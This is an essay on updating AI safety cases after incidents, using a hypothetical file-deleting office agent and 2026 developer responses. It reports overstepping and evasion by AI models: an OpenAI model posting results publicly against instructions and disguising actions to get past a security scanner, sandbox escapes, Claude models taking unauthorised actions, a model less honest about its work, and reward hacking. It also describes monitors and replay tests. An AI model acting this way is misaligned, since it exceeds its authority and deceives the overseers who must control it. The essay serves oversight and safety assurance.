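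While it waits for the answer, the company should lower its confidence in the other three claims. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the mock stores were at fault, its confidence in each should fall to 78 per cent (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5).

A failure can also be evidence about the people who built the system. Littlewood and Wright imagined a team that scraps its failed software and writes a replacement. The original failure might still lower an assessor's expectations of the replacement, because it suggests that the team isn't very competent or that the problem is hard.

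A second Waymo repair is now in doubt. Waymo (2026) told regulators that it began updating its software on 16 June after problems around construction zones, and began returning its cars to freeways on 25 June. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways because some had entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US and filed a recall over closed freeway lanes, but it is still working on the remedy. If the cars that entered the zones already had the June update, and both repairs left their original faults in place, there would be good reason to suspect the way Waymo validates repairs. If the later incidents had new causes, they would cast much less doubt on Waymo's other repairs.

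## Revising the safety case after an incident

To decide what to tell its customers, the office agent's company has to update its risk estimate and also find and revise the part of its safety case that the lost contracts put in doubt.

### From the top claim down to the evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits such a case to a given context. This limit matters after an incident because a developer can sometimes change the context instead of the system.

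A safety case is a tree, with a top claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence at the bottom. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) allows five kinds of step between levels, and the office agent's case could use all of them. "Safe with your files" is too vague to test, so a *concretion* replaces it with "fewer than 1 unauthorised deletion in 1,000 tasks". A *decomposition* splits that claim into one about deletions by command and one about deletions by overwriting, and needs a side claim that files can't be lost any other way. A *substitution* uses mock document stores in place of customers' real ones. A *calculation* turns the number of clean trials into an upper bound, and *evidence incorporation* supports the trial count with the test logs. A claim counts as true only if every claim beneath it and any side claim also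 count as true.

### How an incident becomes a defeater

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a step in a safety case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason a claim might be false, an undermining defeater is a reason the evidence might be unreliable, and an undercutting defeater is a reason the conclusion might not follow even from good evidence.

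The lost contracts could lead to any of these defeaters. A finding that the agent deletes files in 1 task in 200 would rebut the top claim. A test script that missed overwritten files would undermine the test log. If the log is accurate but the mock stores rarely contained look-alike file names, that would undercut the company's use of mock stores in place of real ones.

The three types belong to eliminative argumentation, which builds on a method that Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein set out in *Eliminative Induction*. The analyst lists the reasons a claim could be false and tries to rule them out, rather than collecting reasons to believe it. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, defines confidence as the absence of doubt, so confidence grows as doubts are removed. A company that lists only a few doubts can therefore become very confident quickly.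 *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter kind of safety case, calls for developers to search for defeaters and build counter-cases, partly to protect themselves from confirmation bias. After an incident, developers have at least one doubt that they didn't need to search for.

In Bloomfield and colleagues' method, the company would attach a doubt to its safety case as soon as it heard about the contracts. The doubt could be as vague as "something is wrong here". Until somebody investigates, the doubted claim and every claim above it count as unsupported. They may still be true, but the company can't cite the case as a reason for confidence.

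The investigation may refute the defeater, for example by finding that the customer's own software deleted the contracts. The company can then leave its argument unchanged and keep the defeater as a note for future reviewers. If the investigation sustains the defeater, the company has to change the case and perhaps the agent. It may also accept the flaw as a residual risk if the risk is small enough. Someone outside the company should check that judgement, because the company avoids paying for a repair whenever it decides a risk is small.

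A company can also answer one defeater with another, but Bloomfield and colleagues warn against simply denying the first. If the defeater is "the agent deletes files without permission" and the answer is "no, it doesn't", the two negations cancel out, returning the company to its original claim with no new evidence. The answer usually has to dispute something specific in the investigation, such as the times in the log. This rule would prevent many ad hoc attempts to rescue the original claim.

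The method doesn't determine which step to change, and Bloomfield and colleagues say no calculation can. This is Duhem's problem again. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until its developers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt, but acknowledges that AI developers work under time pressure and must prioritize. The office agent's company should probably start with the mock stores, because its claims about overwriting, emailing and sharing files depend on them too.

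Safety cases can also go out of date without anyone complaining. *Safety cases for frontier AI* leaves when and how to update them after deployment to further research. One idea is a *dynamic* safety case, which ties each claim to a measurement from real use and reopens the claim if the measurement passes a set limit. Suppose the office agent handles 10,000 tasks a week. If it makes unauthorised deletions in 1 task in 1,000, it will average 10 a week and reach 16 or more in about one week in 20. The company could reopen its claim after any week with at least 16. An agent with a rate only slightly above 1 in 1,000 might go many weeks without reaching 16, so the company should also keep a running total.

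### Five outcomes for the office agent

Once the company has investigated, or decided that it can't wait for the investigation to finish, it has five options.

| Outcome | What the company then claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the claim | Fewer than 1 unauthorised deletion in 1,000 tasks | Proof that the agent didn't delete the contracts, or counts of tasks and failures that fit the claim |
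| Narrow it | The same limit, except in folders where drafts and signed contracts have similar names | Reruns that confirm the cause, an exception that customers can recognise, and enough clean trials on all other tasks |
| Add a safeguard | The same limit, for the agent together with an approval filter | Trials in which the agent attempts a deletion and the filter stops it |
| Suspend it | Nothing for now | A serious unresolved doubt, and a written statement of what would resolve it |
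| Withdraw it | Nothing, or a weaker limit | Evidence that the true rate is above the limit, or that the tests were irrelevant and nothing else supports the claim |

Counts from real use can be enough to justify keeping the claim. If the company knows of one deletion in 50,000 tasks, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is 4.74/50,000, or about 1 in 10,500. Even if it hears about only a tenth of all deletions, the bound stays just below 1 in 1,000.

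Even with the narrower claim, the company would still need about 3,000 clean trials, all outside the excluded folders, or good data from customers, to state it with 95 per cent confidence. It also has to protect customers who keep their contracts in the excluded folders, for example by switching off the delete tool there.

Testing a safeguard may take far fewer trials, because investigators can provoke the attempts it has to stop. Suppose the agent attempts an unauthorised deletion in 1 task in 200. To meet the limit of 1 in 1,000, an approval filter has to stop at least 80 per cent of these attempts. If it stops 14 out of 14, the company can be 95 per cent confident that it meets this requirement, since a filter that stops only 80 per cent would stop all 14 about 4 per cent of the time (0.8¹⁴). But the attempts in the trials have to resemble those in use. The result would show very little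 if, for example, the deployed agent got round the filter by overwriting files instead of deleting them.

Suspending the system should require the least evidence, because customers may lose their files if the company wrongly keeps it running, whereas a needless suspension costs the company money. The company should write down in advance the conditions for ending the suspension. Otherwise, it will be tempted to resume service when sales start to fall.

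Five unauthorised deletions in the first 1,000 uses would justify withdrawal, because an agent whose deletion rate was at the claimed limit would produce that many only about 0.4 per cent of the time. The company should also tell the customers who relied on the claim. It may well respond in stages, for example by suspending the claim on the first day, adding a filter in the second week and narrowing the claim once the reruns finish.

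### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had suspended and then restored use of an internal model. The model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. A limited group of employees was using it under monitoring when it began to misbehave in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one kept looking for a way around it. In one case it published its results on a public site, despite instructions to post them only to an internal channel. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it disguised its actions to get past. Each step in such a sequence could look acceptable, so controls that examined one action at a time were no longer enough.

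OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs. It also gave users a clearer view of the model's work and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards since.

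#### What the replay can support

The replay is reasonable evidence that the monitor can recognise behaviour OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI doesn't say how many environments it replayed or how many actions the safeguards missed. If the safeguards had caught 18 of 20 actions, the true miss rate could still be as high as 28 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

OpenAI notes that the model might not repeat the same action in a replay, because of randomness and imperfections in the reconstructed environments. If the model behaves well in a replay, that replay can't show whether the monitor would have caught it behaving badly.

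The severity ratings are also open to question. One missed action was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out, so it did no harm. In Bouke's terms it was an attempt that happened to fail, though someone who counts only effects would call it minor.

Developers can repeat a test exactly by replaying a recording of an incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, well before the break-in. However, a recording can't show how the agents would have reacted to an interruption. OpenAI had also strengthened its monitoring in response to the same incident, so the monitoring ought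 to do well on this test.

An incident in September was a better test. A model in training exploited a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. The monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. This is encouraging, but it is one success, and OpenAI can't count the incidents its monitoring missed.

#### The missing requirement

A verification engineer who had spent decades checking chips and self-driving cars criticised OpenAI for never tracing the public posting to the written requirement it violated. OpenAI's Model Spec already covered the case. It ranks an explicit instruction from the system's owner above instructions that come with a task, and it requires models to ask first if they are unsure about a costly or irreversible action. OpenAI mentions neither provision in its account. The engineer considers such an omission a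 classic warning sign of a faulty process.

The engineer later examined OpenAI's published tests for the Model Spec. The general clause on which instructions take priority had 47 test prompts. The clause on when a user implicitly delegates authority to outside material had none, and neither did the clauses on confirming irreversible actions. OpenAI says it uses internal evaluations to test how agents behave, so those may cover the clauses that the public tests miss.

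Tracing the requirement would lead OpenAI to the other tests that should have checked it, and to any other claims that rely on those tests' results.

### When a test becomes training material

OpenAI reports that improving a model's scores on evaluations built from incidents led to safer behaviour in production. It gives no figures, though the claim is plausible. These evaluations contain situations that have already caused trouble, but they become much weaker evidence once a developer trains on them, because the model can pass by learning those particular cases.

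Suppose the office agent's company trains the agent on 50 reconstructions of the lost contracts. The company thinks the agent is equally likely to have learned a general habit of checking files before deleting them or to have learned to be careful only with contracts. An agent with the general habit would have a 99 per cent chance of passing all 50 cases, and one that is careful only with contracts would have a 95 per cent chance. Passing all 50 would therefore raise the probability that the agent has the general habit from 50 to 51 per cent.

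A *held-out* test is one that the developer keeps out of training. Suppose the company has set aside folders of invoices, photographs and scanned letters, and an agent that is careful only with contracts would pass a test on these 30 per cent of the time. After a pass, the probability that the agent has the general habit rises to 77 per cent. A pass on folders of other contracts, with new names and dates, would have raised it much less.

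The verification engineer proposed a systematic way to build such tests for conflicting instructions. The developer lists the features that could matter, such as who gave the instruction, whether the action is reversible and how far into the task the conflict arises. The developer then generates random scenarios for every combination of features, trains the model on some and tests it on others. With three sources of instruction, two levels of reversibility and three stages of a task, there are 18 combinations. If the developer runs 3,000 trials without a failure, divided evenly among the combinations, each gets about 167, which puts an upper bound of about 1.8 per cent on its failure rate. The engineer concedes that this method doesn't deal with a model that deliberately works out how to beat the tests.

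Held-out tests also become less reliable when the company uses them to choose which version of its agent to release. If it rejects five versions because of their results on the held-out folders and releases the sixth, it should report all six results and prepare new folders.

### What developers changed after the summer of 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) responds to two sets of incidents. In the first, which Anthropic disclosed in July, its Claude models reached real computer systems in three cases because a third party had misconfigured a test environment. In the second, which the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

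Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants evaluators to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, state explicit limits in the prompt, and monitor every run so that they can stop it if necessary. The limits should be instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access", because a model that believes it has no internet access may mistake a real website for part of the exercise.

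Anthropic also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their recklessness in pursuing a narrow goal. It hasn't yet established how far the models realised that the systems were real, so it is rerunning the models with targeted changes to the environment. It has therefore accepted the defeater about its test environments but is still investigating the one about its models. It also plans to work with METR on an independent review.

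Anthropic also hypothesizes that flaws in training contributed. During a month-long freeze in April, it flagged more than 10 per cent of its reinforcement-learning environments for problems that included tasks a model could pass by cheating. Human reviewers had also sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings. To test the hypothesis, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded, or could have rewarded, cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much.

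Including a deliberately flawed model makes this a better test than most. That model failed, which shows that the simulations can expose a bad model and gives the public models' results some weight. Those results are weaker evidence because another language model simulated all the tools, which may have made the scenarios easier to recognise. The experiment also shows only that rewarding cheating *can* lead to such behaviour, and Anthropic doesn't claim that this was the sole cause of the incidents.

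OpenAI began by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a new rule for likely violations of critical security boundaries. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, staff had let the run that led to the Hugging Face incident continue after a correct alert. The monitoring increases the compute needed for the activity it covers by an estimated 20 per cent.

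OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* followed on 16 September, with six reports. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, any employee can flag a case. OpenAI aims to publish reports on simple cases within six business days and on those needing minor investigation within 12, but has set no deadline for complex cases. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) notes that OpenAI had acknowledged some earlier incidents only after outsiders reported them. OpenAI says the six reports aren't evidence of how often models misbehave, so outsiders can use them to question a safety claim but not to estimate a rate.

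On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Safety cases usually support a decision to deploy a system, so this would move the argument much earlier. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure that this would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

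At about the same time, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had been less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to go beyond what the user had authorised. After the September escape, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and no longer relies on sandboxing alone. As a model gains wider access, OpenAI depends less on the sandbox and more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls. Its claims about how a model will behave therefore matter most when it has the least control over the model's environment,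 which is also when those claims are hardest to test.

### What the law requires

Legal duties are narrower than these voluntary changes and apply mainly to serious harm and the largest models. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and to report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

The Act's Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The final Code lists what the analysis should contain but, like the draft that Ezell and colleagues criticised, doesn't prescribe a method. Signatories must also update their Model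 Report, the Code's nearest equivalent to a safety case, if they have reason to think that their justification for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. A sustained defeater would often meet that test.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers will have to investigate serious incidents, and to inform the authorities before changing a system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

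California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has applied since January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The report must briefly describe the incident but need not analyze its cause. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

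California's SB 53 treats a model's deception of its developer to get around controls as a critical safety incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's long-running model disguised its actions from a scanner, but whether this raised the risk of a catastrophe is debatable, and the developer is the first to judge. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU Code. OpenAI applies the framework's risk assessment to released models and, in some cases, to internal use where a model might circumvent oversight.

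The office agent's company would probably not have to report the lost contracts under any of these rules. It may not have trained the model itself, and one customer's missing files are unlikely to count as serious harm to property. Customers who want the company to investigate such losses and revise its claims would have to require this in their agreements with it.
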